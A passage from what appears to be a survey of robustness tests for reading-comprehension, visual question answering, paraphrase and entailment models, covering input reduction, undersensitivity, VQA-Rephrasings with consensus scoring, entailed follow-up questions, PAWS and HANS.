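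f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ).

Their procedure repeatedly deletes one of the least important words, as measured by a faster approximation of this score, as long as the model gives the same answer. On SQuAD, DrQA's questions shrank to an average of 2.27 words. In one example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

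In another example, the passage gives the practice sites of two football teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos", the only one that identifies the team, yet the model's confidence hardly changed. Crowdworkers who saw the shortened SQuAD questions scored 31.72 F1, compared with 80.58 for those who saw the full questions.

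It is not clear what a model should do with a question like "did". DrQA had to return some span, and Feng and colleagues mainly argue that it should have been less confident. Other tests keep the question grammatical, as in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, where a visual model answered "very" to "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" and gave the same answer when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical". The table system kept more than half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted everything from the questions except "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker for words that match the table. For SQuAD, the researchers kept all the words and found that important ones often had little influence. In "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", the word "Super" contributed little to the answer, and a distractor about "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled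 the model.

Negation gives a clearer test because a question and its negative rarely have the same answer. Sen and Saffari turned every test question into its negative, as in "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and scored how often the models still returned the original answer. The model trained on Natural Questions scored 68.9, almost as high as its 73.5 on the unchanged questions, so it mostly ignored the negation. The SQuAD model scored only 2.0, but it may not have understood negation either. Since 85% of the SQuAD training questions that contain "n't" have no answer, the model could have learned to refuse whenever it saw a negative.

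Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, carried out the most thorough search for this fault, which they call undersensitivity and which is the same as over-stability. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT on SQuAD 2.0, so it could reply that a question had no answer. They then replaced names in the questions with other names of the same kind, such as one place for another, and looked for a changed question x′ that satisfied

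P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the model's answer to the original question x. The model thus had to become more confident in an answer that should no longer fit. For example, it answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability to "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" When Robert Oppenheimer replaced Fort Caroline, the probability rose to 99%.

The search succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer, using up to six replacements per question and 256 random candidates at each step. It succeeded less often against RoBERTa, at 34.5%. A second version, which could replace any word with another of the same part of speech, succeeded on 95% of questions when the search was large enough.

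These rates need the same correction for validity as the flip rates for paraphrases, except that here a rewrite is invalid if the original answer is still right. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each type and found that 84% of those that replaced names, but only 51% of those that replaced other words, were well-formed questions with a different answer or none. Some of the rest made no sense, and others kept the original answer, as when "annual carriage fees" became "every year carriage fees". Multiplying success by validity gives about 46% for names and 48% for other words, which almost eliminates the large gap between the two searches. Both are worst-case figures, since the search could try thousands of versions of each question. Nobody would ask some of the valid questions, such as which city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation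 Limited".

The questions on which the search failed are consistent with the matching rule. "What" questions made up 56.4% of them but only 42.1% of those on which the search succeeded. "Who" and "when" indicate the type of phrase to look for, so a model can often find the answer without the rest of the question. "What" is less specific, and Welbl and colleagues suggest that models then have to use more of the other words.

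They also retrained BERT with randomly altered questions labeled as unanswerable. The search for name replacements then succeeded on only 18.9% of questions, and the overall F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at 76.5. But the score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7, so part of the gain in robustness came from refusing more often. Refusal can't explain all of the gain, because a model retrained this way also improved from 66.0 to 70.3 on Jia and Liang's ADDSENT questions, which all have answers in the passage.

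## Reworded questions about images

Models that answer questions about images can use shortcuts, though they can't match a question's words to a sentence in a passage, as the SQuAD models often did. *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) mentions two shortcuts that work on VQA, the standard data set for the task. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "yes" is right for 87% of those that begin "Do you see a". A model that relies on such openings is likely to have trouble when someone rewords them.

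The SEARs for images had exposed this weakness one replacement rule at a time. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured it with questions people reworded by hand and proposed a training method that uses generated questions.

### Building VQA-Rephrasings

Shah and colleagues started from the VQA v2.0 validation set, which has 214,354 questions about 40,504 images. They randomly chose one question per image and collected three rewordings of each question in two stages.

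In the first stage, annotators saw the original question with its correct answer and reworded the question so that the answer stayed the same. In the second, annotators compared each rewording with the original and marked it invalid if it was ungrammatical or if the two questions would plausibly have different answers. They rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, about 1.1%, and returned these to the first stage. Including the originals, the data set has 162,016 questions in 40,504 groups.

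In a trial with 50 questions, annotators did best when the instructions contained only examples of invalid rewordings, with explanations. The rewordings average 7.15 words, compared with 6.32 for questions in VQA v2.0. The two sets have a similar mix of parts of speech, so the annotators did not just pad the questions with adjectives.

Some groups are close to synonymous. For example, "How many parking meters do you see?" became "What is the quantity of parking meters present?" Other groups are looser, as when "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" became "Are there more yachts or fishing boats?" and "What type of boats are mainly in the harbour?" A harbor that caters to yachts could be full of fishing boats on the day of the photograph, so these questions are equivalent only in the sense that they have the same answer for this picture.

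Pythia, a version of which had won the 2018 VQA Challenge, gave four different answers to "What is in the basket?" and its three rewordings: banana, remote, paper and pizza. For "Is it safe to turn left?" and its rewordings, it answered yes twice and no twice.

### The consensus score

In the standard VQA scoring, ten people answer each question, and a model's answer a earns credit according to n, the number of people who gave exactly the same answer:

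accuracy(a) = min(n/3, 1).

An answer that three people gave earns full credit, and an answer that one person gave earns a third. Shah and colleagues count an answer as correct if it earns any credit at all. For a group Q of m questions, the consensus score is the share of subsets of size k in which every answer is correct:

CS(k) = Σ S(Q′) / C(m, k).

The sum is over all subsets Q′ of size k. S(Q′) is 1 if the model answers every question in Q′ correctly and 0 otherwise, and C(m, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The score for the data set is the average over all groups.

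If a model answers three of the four questions in a group correctly, CS(1) is 0.75. Three of the six possible pairs contain only correctly answered questions, so CS(2) is 0.50. Only one of the four triples does, so CS(3) is 0.25. CS(4) is 0 because the full group includes the wrong answer.

| Correct answers in the group | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
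| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that gives the same wrong answer to all four wordings has a perfect flip rate of zero, but its consensus score is also zero, because the score counts only consistency on correct answers. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores above zero on groups where "yes" is correct, but it gets all or none of each group right, so its score is the same at every k. CS(1) thus reflects accuracy, and the fall from CS(1) to CS(4) reflects inconsistency. CS(4) alone reflects both, so a model can raise it just by becoming more accurate.

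### The first results

Shah and colleagues tested four existing models. MUTAN represents the whole question as one vector, while the other three work with its individual words. BUTD (bottom-up top-down attention), which won the VQA Challenge in 2017, focuses on image regions that an object detector picks out. Pythia and BAN (bilinear attention networks) also weigh the question's words by their importance for the image. All figures are percentages, and the two accuracy columns use standard partial-credit scoring.

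| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, rewordings | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08 | 46.87 | 56.68 | 43.63 | 38.94 | 32.76 |
| BUTD | 61.51 | 51.22 | 60.55 | 46.96 | 40.54 | 34.47 |
| Pythia | 64.08 | 54.20 | 63.43 | 52.03 | 45.94 | 39.49 |
| BAN | 64.97 | 55.87 | 64.88 | 53.08 | 47.45 | 39.87 |

Rewording lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points, most for MUTAN and least for BAN. The models got all four questions right, measured as CS(4), in only 33% to 40% of groups. If the four answers in a group were independent, BAN would have gotten all four right in about 18% of groups (0.6488⁴), so its mistakes cluster on certain images and questions. If BAN had been perfectly consistent, its CS(4) would have equaled its CS(1), at 64.88.

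The fall from CS(1) to CS(4) also gives the minimum share of groups that were mixed, meaning they had some right and some wrong answers. A mixed group adds at most 0.75 to the difference between the two scores. The difference for MUTAN is 23.92 points, so at least 23.92/0.75, or about 32%, of its groups were mixed. The same calculation gives minimums of 32% to 35% for the other models.

The consensus scores in the table don't quite add up. From the worked cases above, the share of groups with exactly two correct answers must be

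6 × (CS(2) − 2·CS(3) + CS(4)).

This comes to −9% for MUTAN, −2% for Pythia and −12% for BAN, but it cannot be negative. Some groups may have been incomplete when the team calculated the scores, or its code may have differed from the published formula. The general pattern is probably right, but small differences between these scores are not reliable.

The scores from a later study are consistent with one another. In *Contrast and Classify*, Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020) report 67.58, 60.04, 55.53 and 52.36 for a newer model, which they trained in the usual way but with extra back-translated questions. Solving the equations for these figures shows that the model got all four questions right in about 52% of groups and all four wrong in 20%, with mixed results in the remaining 27% or so.

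### Several acceptable answers

Some of the measured loss may come from the questions and the scoring rather than the models, because many questions about images have more than one good answer. *VQA* (2015), which introduced the original data set, notes that "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be correct answers to the same question. *Visual Question* (2016) found that people most often agreed on one answer but regularly gave as many as three. They disagreed because the image didn't show enough, because the question was subjective, or because they used synonyms or different levels of detail.

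The consensus score is lenient about such questions because it counts an answer as correct if even one annotator gave it. In the table, BAN's average accuracy over all four questions, with partial credit, is (64.97 + 3 × 55.87)/4, or 58.1, while its CS(1) is 64.88. The gap is between 6.7 and 6.8 points for all four models. Under the standard accuracy, an answer that only one person gave loses two thirds of the credit, and an answer that two people gave loses one third. So in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, only one or two of the ten annotators had given the model's answer.

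This leniency can hide changes in a model's answers. Suppose seven people answer "yes" to a question about a photograph and three answer "no". A model that alternates between yes and no over the four wordings still gets full marks for accuracy and a consensus score of 1 at every k. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) criticized the accuracy rule for accepting directly opposed answers in many cases.

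The scoring can also create failures. Kant and colleagues show their model answering one wording in the singular and another in the plural. Scoring requires an exact match, so one of those answers could score zero if no annotator had written it. Looser rewordings can also invite different answers. Shah and colleagues describe no new round of answering, so they presumably scored the model's answers to rewordings against the answers people had given to the original question. People who read "luxury yachts or fishing boats" would mostly pick one of the two. "What type of boats are mainly in the harbour?" doesn't offer that choice, so a model could reasonably answer "sailboats" and still score zero. This effect lowers the scores of rewordings but not of originals, so it probably inflates the drop of 9 to 12 points.

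Testing people on the same groups of questions would show how much of BAN's loss comes from the questions and the scoring rule, but Shah and colleagues report no such test. The best available evidence is a comparison between models. Before Kant and colleagues added the extra questions, their newer model scored 66.46 on the standard VQA validation set, almost the same as BAN's 66.04, but its CS(4) was 51.82, compared with 39.87 for BAN. The questions and the scoring rule were the same for both models, so they cannot explain these 12 points of BAN's loss, unless the two teams calculated the score differently. Two models with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test questions can therefore differ greatly in how they handle rewording.

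### Questions that follow from an answer

A model can also contradict itself when the second question is not a rewording of the first. If it answers "red" to "What color is the rose?", it should answer "yes" to "Is the rose red?" The answer to the first question implies, or entails, the answer to the second. *Are Red Roses Red?* generates such follow-up questions automatically for 67.3% of the VQA data, using hand-written rules and a grammatical parser. There are three types:

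- Logical equivalence turns the question and answer into a yes/no question. If "What room is this?" has the answer "bathroom", then "Is this a bathroom?" has the answer "yes".
- A necessary condition asks about something that must hold if the answer is right, such as "Is there a bathroom in the picture?"
- Mutual exclusion asks about something that the answer rules out, such as "Is this a kitchen?"

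To check that the implications were real, Ribeiro and colleagues showed workers an original question and its answer but not the picture. The workers answered 99% of the follow-up questions, and 97% of those answers were correct. They answered only 13% of control questions about the same pictures.

The researchers then measured how often each model also answered the follow-ups correctly for the questions it had answered correctly. SAAA is a simple baseline, and Count is a model with a special counting module.

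| Model | Accuracy | Equivalence | Necessary condition | Mutual exclusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 61.5 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 72.7 |
| Count | 65.2 | 81.2 | 92.0 | 42.8 | 75.0 |
| BAN | 64.5 | 73.1 | 87.3 | 50.4 | 72.5 |

The models did worst on mutual exclusion, where random guessing would score 50%. A preference for "yes" could explain much of this pattern. In the published examples, the right answer is "yes" for equivalence and necessary conditions and "no" for mutual exclusion, so a model that always said "yes" would score 100% on the first two and 0% on the third.

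The models had particular difficulty with numbers in questions. When a model had correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?", the researchers asked "Are there 2 birds?" SAAA was right on 35.3% of such questions, BAN on 32.2% and Count on only 22.4%, despite its counting module. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, which has numbers in 12.3% of its answers but in only 0.3% of its questions.

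Reading models had similar trouble. One SQuAD passage says of Kublai's eldest son, Zhenjin, that "he died before Kublai in 1285". A model correctly answered "1285" to "When did Zhenjin die?" but answered "Kublai" to "Who died in 1285?" Four reading models were consistent on 70.9% to 72.9% of follow-ups, even though any overlap with the right answer counted as consistent.

In *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019) built ConVQA, which has two sets of related questions about images. They generated the first set from structured image descriptions, so a white sofa yields questions about whether it is white, whether it is black and what color it is. Workers cleaned part of this set for testing. For the second set, workers wrote follow-up questions that require common sense and were told to avoid simple paraphrases. For example, if a picture shows a vegetarian pizza, the answer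 to "is there pepperoni on the pizza?" should be "no".

A model of the same type as BUTD answered 70.34% of the cleaned questions correctly, but got every question right in only 36.25% of the sets. On the common-sense questions, the figures were 60.03% and 26.13%. Ray and colleagues call the second figure in each pair "perfect consistency". Like CS(4), it fails a whole set for one wrong answer. With about 3.5 questions per image, the model would get roughly 17% of the common-sense sets fully right if its answers were independent of one another, not far below the actual 26%. On VQA-Rephrasings, BUTD got all four questions right in 34% of groups, where independence would give 13%. Getting one question right thus seems to raise the chance of getting an entailed question right by less than it does for a reworded question, although the two scoring rules differ.

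Entailed questions test something different from rewording. The correct answers usually vary within a set, so a model can't pass by giving the same answer every time. Questions with the same meaning are interchangeable, but an implication may hold in only one direction, as "one bird" implies that there are birds but not the reverse. A failure can also have more causes. A model that reports pepperoni on a vegetarian pizza may lack a fact about food or have misread the picture, while a model that changes its answer between "What is in the basket?" and "What is contained in the basket?" has the same facts and picture both times.

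*Correlation Information Bottleneck* (2022) describes two tests that edit the image instead of rewording the question. In the first, the edit should not affect the answer, so any change in the answer counts as a flip. In the second, the edit should reduce a count by one, so a model fails if its new answer is not exactly one less than its old one.

### Later vision-language models

Newer models, which combine a large language model with an image encoder, still show the problem on some tests. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tried eight wordings of a question about an object's color on 100 samples per model. All eight answers agreed 81.7% of the time, averaged over three open models. A larger model, InternVL-26B, was less stable, giving the answer that matched the image in 55% to 57% of cases when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe" and in more than 76%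 with the other wordings.

*Tinted Frames* (2026) repeats the entailment test in a modern form. It takes only the open-ended questions that a model answered correctly and asks them again as yes/no or multiple-choice questions. On GQA, a general set of questions about images, three open models each failed at least one of the new forms more than 15% of the time. These rates may not apply to the strongest systems of 2026, which are newer than the models tested.

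Researchers have also revisited how to score accuracy and consistency together. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) measures the two separately on reworded questions and combines them with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either one is low. One version of the LLaVA model had an accuracy of 36.18 and a consistency of 48.55, so some of its matching answers must have been wrong.

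Accuracy alone can completely miss inconsistent answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy, yet 8% to 23% of the answers changed, so changes from right to wrong must have roughly canceled those from wrong to right. A low flip rate can also mislead. *PSF-Med* (2026), a set of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with three to five paraphrases each, warns that a model given only the text can achieve a low rate by relying on the usual answers to such questions. The consensus score only partly guards against this, because such a model will still be consistently right whenever the usual answer is correct.

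## Sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning

A model can pass an invariance test by ignoring most of its input. Consider a paraphrase detector that only counts words. If b(s) records how often each word occurs in sentence s, the detector computes

f(s, t) = g(b(s), b(t)).

Reordering t does not change b(t), so it cannot change the output. The detector therefore passes every test that only reorders words. But it also treats "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as the same request. Catching this fault requires pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings.

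The flights example comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, which introduced a data set of 108,463 such pairs, some with the same meaning and some without. The standard data could not show the problem, because only about 1,000 of the roughly 400,000 pairs in Quora Question Pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. That leaves about 200 pairs, or one in 2,000, with the same words but different meanings, so a detector that assumes the same words always mean the same thing loses almost no accuracy on a Quora test set.

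Partial word overlap is also a good clue to whether two Quora questions are paraphrases. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) divided the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the pair. This ratio averaged 0.51 for paraphrases and 0.34 for other pairs.

### Building PAWS

Zhang and colleagues first made new sentences by swapping words within sentences from Quora and Wikipedia:

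1. A program tags each word with its part of speech. Another program marks names of people, places and organizations, and these labels replace the tags where the program is confident.
2. The sequence of tags becomes a template. For the flights, this is roughly "flights from LOCATION to LOCATION".
3. A search fills the slots from left to right with words of the right type from the original sentence, using each word once. After each slot it keeps the 100 partial sentences that a language model scores as most probable (a beam search).
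4. The best result s′ other than the original s survives if LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3, where LM is the log-probability under the language model. If the logarithms are natural, s′ can be at most about 20 times less probable than s.

Only about 3% of the candidates passed. The researchers also removed 99% of the pairs that only reordered a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A", because these were so common.

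Annotators then read each new sentence without seeing its source. Of 16,280 sentences made from Quora questions, they accepted 10,699, corrected 3,626 and rejected 1,955. Five annotators judged whether each remaining sentence was a paraphrase of its source, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. For example, they dropped "Why is the 20th-century music so different from the 21st music?" and a version with the centuries swapped, because only three of the five judged that the meanings differed. The final Quora part of PAWS has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases.

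Swapping words in Wikipedia sentences changed the meaning 88% of the time, so the researchers produced more paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. They kept the five best translations in each direction, which gives up to 25 candidates per sentence, and discarded any that differed too much from the original in how often each word appears (a cosine similarity below 0.9). They also wanted the word order to change, so they linked matching words in the two sentences and calculated the share of pairs of links that cross. Six links form 15 pairs, so if nine pairs cross, the inversion rate is 9/15, or 0.6. They required at least half of the selected pairs to have a rate above 0.02, which is a low threshold. Annotators judged 94.9% of the back-translated pairs to be paraphrases.

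Most swapped pairs were not paraphrases and most back-translated pairs were, so a model could have scored well by recognizing the style of machine translation. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing swapped sentences with back-translated ones. Suppose s₁ is "flights from New York to Florida", s₂ is the swapped version and s₁′ is a back-translated version, "flights to Florida from NYC". If annotators judged that s₁′ means the same as s₁ and s₂ does not, then s₂ and s₁′ must differ in meaning. If both are paraphrases of s₁, they are paraphrases of each other. If neither is, the labels don't show whether they mean the same thing, so the researchers left the pair out. The Wikipedia part has 65,401 pairs, 44.2% of them paraphrases. A further 30,397 Wikipedia pairs come from swapping alone.

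### One habit behind the low scores

The researchers trained six models on Quora Question Pairs and tested them on 677 pairs from the Quora part of PAWS. They then retrained the models with 11,988 other PAWS pairs added. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | Quora test | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, trained on Quora and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
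| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

The bag-of-words model compares the words and adjacent word pairs of two sentences. ESIM adds layers to a bidirectional LSTM. DecAtt aligns the words of one sentence with those of the other but ignores their order. DIIN compares short phrases across the two sentences, and BERT processes both sentences together.

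Guessing at random would score 50%, so BERT's 33.5% cannot come from random errors. A program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31% if the 677 test pairs had the same mix as the whole Quora part. The true figure may be slightly lower. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) reports that the ELECTRA-large model got 93.7% of the paraphrases right, 42.0% of the other pairs and 56.6% overall, which implies that about 28% of the test pairs are paraphrases.

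Bandel and colleagues also tested RoBERTa after one pass through the Quora training data. The smaller version correctly classified 93.7% of the paraphrases but only 9.3% of the other pairs, so it labeled nearly every pair with the same words a paraphrase. Since 28% of the pairs were paraphrases, its overall accuracy was about 33%, almost exactly the same as BERT's.

Changing the cutoff would not have helped much, because the scores from BERT trained on Quora alone barely separated the true paraphrases from the other pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which is 100 when every paraphrase scores above every non-paraphrase. A random ordering gets roughly the percentage of pairs that are paraphrases, here about 30. BERT reached 35.1.

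Adding the PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 85.0% and its AUC to 83.1. Answering "not a paraphrase" every time would score only about 70%, so BERT had not simply switched to that answer. The LSTM, ESIM and DecAtt stayed below 70% even after retraining. Their large gains therefore prove less than they seem to, although their AUC scores, between 48 and 52, show that they had learned something.

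BERT's accuracy on Quora stayed at 90.5%. That is reassuring about ordinary questions, but it is a poor measure of performance on Quora pairs with identical words. These make up about one pair in 400, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only a quarter of a point. Training could also make a model overcorrect. When annotators corrected a swapped sentence, they sometimes restored its source, which left pairs of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues kept these in the training data because a model trained without them gave identical sentences low similarity scores.

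### Missing examples and model architecture

Models may mistake these pairs for paraphrases because their training data contains too few examples in which word order matters, or because their architecture cannot use word order. The PAWS results support the first explanation for some models and the second for others.

BERT had the same architecture before and after retraining, so its score before retraining must have been due largely to its training data. The same is true of DIIN, which reached 83.8% with about 590,000 parameters and no pretraining, compared with over 100 million parameters for BERT. The bag-of-words model gained only one point from the same 11,988 examples. Its representation of a sentence barely changes when the words are reordered, so more data cannot help it distinguish one word order from another.

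The Wikipedia pairs make the limit clearer because their labels are better balanced. Trained on them, BERT reached 90.4% accuracy and DIIN 88.6%, while the bag-of-words model reached 55.8%. That is exactly the share of non-paraphrases in the whole Wikipedia part, so the model had probably learned only to predict the more common label. DecAtt, which also ignores word order, reached 57.1%. Replacing its word vectors with the output of a bidirectional LSTM, which depends on the surrounding words, raised its accuracy to 68.6%. Training first on 656,000 automatically labeled pairs raised the LSTM version to 88.8% but did not help plain DecAtt, which scored 55.8%.

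The AUC scores of BERT and DIIN rose from about 30 to 74 after training on the first 6,000 Quora pairs from PAWS, and they were still rising when the data ran out. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted only 247 non-paraphrases with identical words in the Quora data. Pretrained models can learn from a few such exceptions, but 247 seems too few for pairs as varied as those in PAWS.

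Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues improved BERT's accuracy on PAWS without training it on any PAWS pairs. They first trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on the Quora data and collected the 71,116 examples that it never learned, or learned and then got wrong again. In this group, paraphrases no longer had more word overlap than other pairs (0.48 against 0.49). They then fine-tuned BERT on all the Quora data and again on this group alone. Its accuracy on PAWS rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, while its accuracy on Quora fell from 90.9% to 89.0%. The Quora data therefore already contained some evidence against the overlap rule, but 48.8% is still far below the 85.0% that BERT reached when PAWS pairs were included in its training.

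Zhang and colleagues also tested whether what a model learns from one kind of text carries over to another. The table gives AUC scores for DIIN, which they always trained on Quora Question Pairs plus the PAWS pairs listed.

| PAWS pairs added | Tested on PAWS, Quora part | Tested on PAWS, Wikipedia part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| Quora part | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| Wikipedia part | 58.5 | 92.9 |
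| Both | 87.0 | 93.4 |

The scores in the first row are close to what a random ordering would get, about 30 on Quora and 44 on Wikipedia. Training on one part raised the score on the other by about 25 points, so DIIN learned something about word order that applies to both Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. Training on examples from the same source raised scores much more.

Training on the roughly 12,000 Quora pairs transferred about as well as training on four times as many Wikipedia pairs. This may be because all the Quora pairs come from swapping, while most of the Wikipedia pairs involve a back-translated sentence. Adding the 30,397 swap-only Wikipedia pairs raised the Wikipedia-trained model's score on Quora from 58.5 to 70.6, which fits this explanation.

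### HANS and textual entailment

Paraphrase detection was not the only task with this weakness. In the same year, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found it in textual entailment, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis. They suspected that models rely on three shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap: a premise implies any sentence made of its words. This wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor".
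- Subsequence: a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise implies any complete phrase in its parse tree. This wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it. All three work well on MNLI, a standard entailment data set with 392,702 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these 133 examples correctly by learning about negation and still keep the overlap shortcut.

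Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), consists of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. For each shortcut, five templates produce pairs where it gives the right answer and five produce pairs where it fails. They chose the words so that every noun could plausibly do or undergo every action. A model therefore can't reject a sentence just because it is implausible, as it could with "The book read the student."

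All four models were trained on MNLI. ESIM and DecAtt were also in the PAWS study, and SPINN builds up each sentence according to its parse tree. The last three columns give percent accuracy on the pairs where each shortcut fails.

| Model | MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecAtt | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
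| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models scored between 93% and 100% on the cases where the shortcuts give the right answer. Since chance is 50%, the near-zero scores on the other half show the same bias toward one answer as on PAWS. BERT did best on the overlap cases, but its accuracy varied. It was right on 39% of cases such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists", and on none in which the subject and object had traded places.

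People also make mistakes on these sentences, but without the same bias toward one answer. Crowdworkers scored 75% when the premise implied the hypothesis and 77% when it did not, counting only the 95 of 200 who answered all the control questions correctly. Three linguists averaged 97%.

HANS again raises the question of whether models fail because of their training data or their architecture. SPINN did better than ESIM and DecAtt on two of the shortcuts after training on the same examples, which suggests that a model's built-in structure affects how much it learns from rare exceptions. But McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to the data. Earlier work had shown that BERT can make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet BERT scored zero on examples that swapped the subject and object.

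McCoy et al. then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data. BERT and ESIM scored 100% on nearly every part of HANS, while DecAtt reached only 26% on the overlap cases it had failed before. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

A perfect score on familiar templates may mean only that the model has memorized them, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT still got every subject-object swap right without having seen that template. But it learned a new shortcut for passive sentences. When the training data contained passives only in pairs where the premise did not imply the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on passive pairs where the premise did imply the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors".

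Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, designed a sharper test of the two explanations. If BERT has the necessary grammar but training on MNLI doesn't teach it to use that grammar, then a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others. If BERT lacks the grammar, it will need many examples of each construction. They took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled each such pair as not entailed. Some labels were wrong, because a sentence like "The buyer met the seller" does entail its swapped version.

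With 405 of these examples, about 0.1% of the training data, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS right. With 1,215, its accuracy on all the pairs where the overlap shortcut fails rose from 28% to 73%. BERT also improved on constructions that the new examples did not contain. For instance, its accuracy on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager" rose from 41% to 89%. Its accuracy on MNLI did not change. These results support the explanation that BERT had failed because its training data lacked such examples.

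Passives were an exception. BERT reached only 13% accuracy on them, and adding passive examples worked even less well. Min and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model may not represent passives well enough for a few examples to help. BERT also lost some accuracy on pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer, so part of the improvement came from BERT being less likely to predict an implication.

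HANS is also easier to learn than PAWS. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each. The models all quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex structures. A model that masters HANS may therefore still rely on word overlap in ordinary text.

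### Paraphrases with few words in common

A detector that relies on word overlap should also make the opposite mistake and reject paraphrases that use different words. PAWS cannot test for this because all its pairs have similar wording. Their structure is similar too. Jayawardena and Yapa (2024) found in *ParaFusion* that turning one sentence's parse tree into the other's took an average of 9.46 edits for the Wikipedia paraphrases in PAWS, compared with 27.02 when they asked ChatGPT for varied paraphrases.

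Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid crowdworkers to write such paraphrases. They count two sentences as paraphrases if each implies the other, and they used an entailment model, a large version of RoBERTa, to decide. A second model, BLEURT, scored how similar the sentences were, usually between −2.2 and 1.1. The payment in dollars for a submission was

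reward = mi / (1 + e^(5 · BLEURT))²,

where mi is 1 if the sentences imply each other and 0 if they don't. A paraphrase with a BLEURT score of 0 earned 25 cents, one with a score of −1 earned almost a dollar, and one with a score of 0.5 earned less than a cent. Workers could check the reward and revise before submitting.

The workers made 5,007 attempts to paraphrase 1,631 sentences. Of these, 53.1% counted as paraphrases with a BLEURT score of at most 0.5, and about three quarters of the sentences received at least one such paraphrase. One worker rewrote "So, can we please get out of here?" as "So is it okay if we please go?", which scored −0.064.

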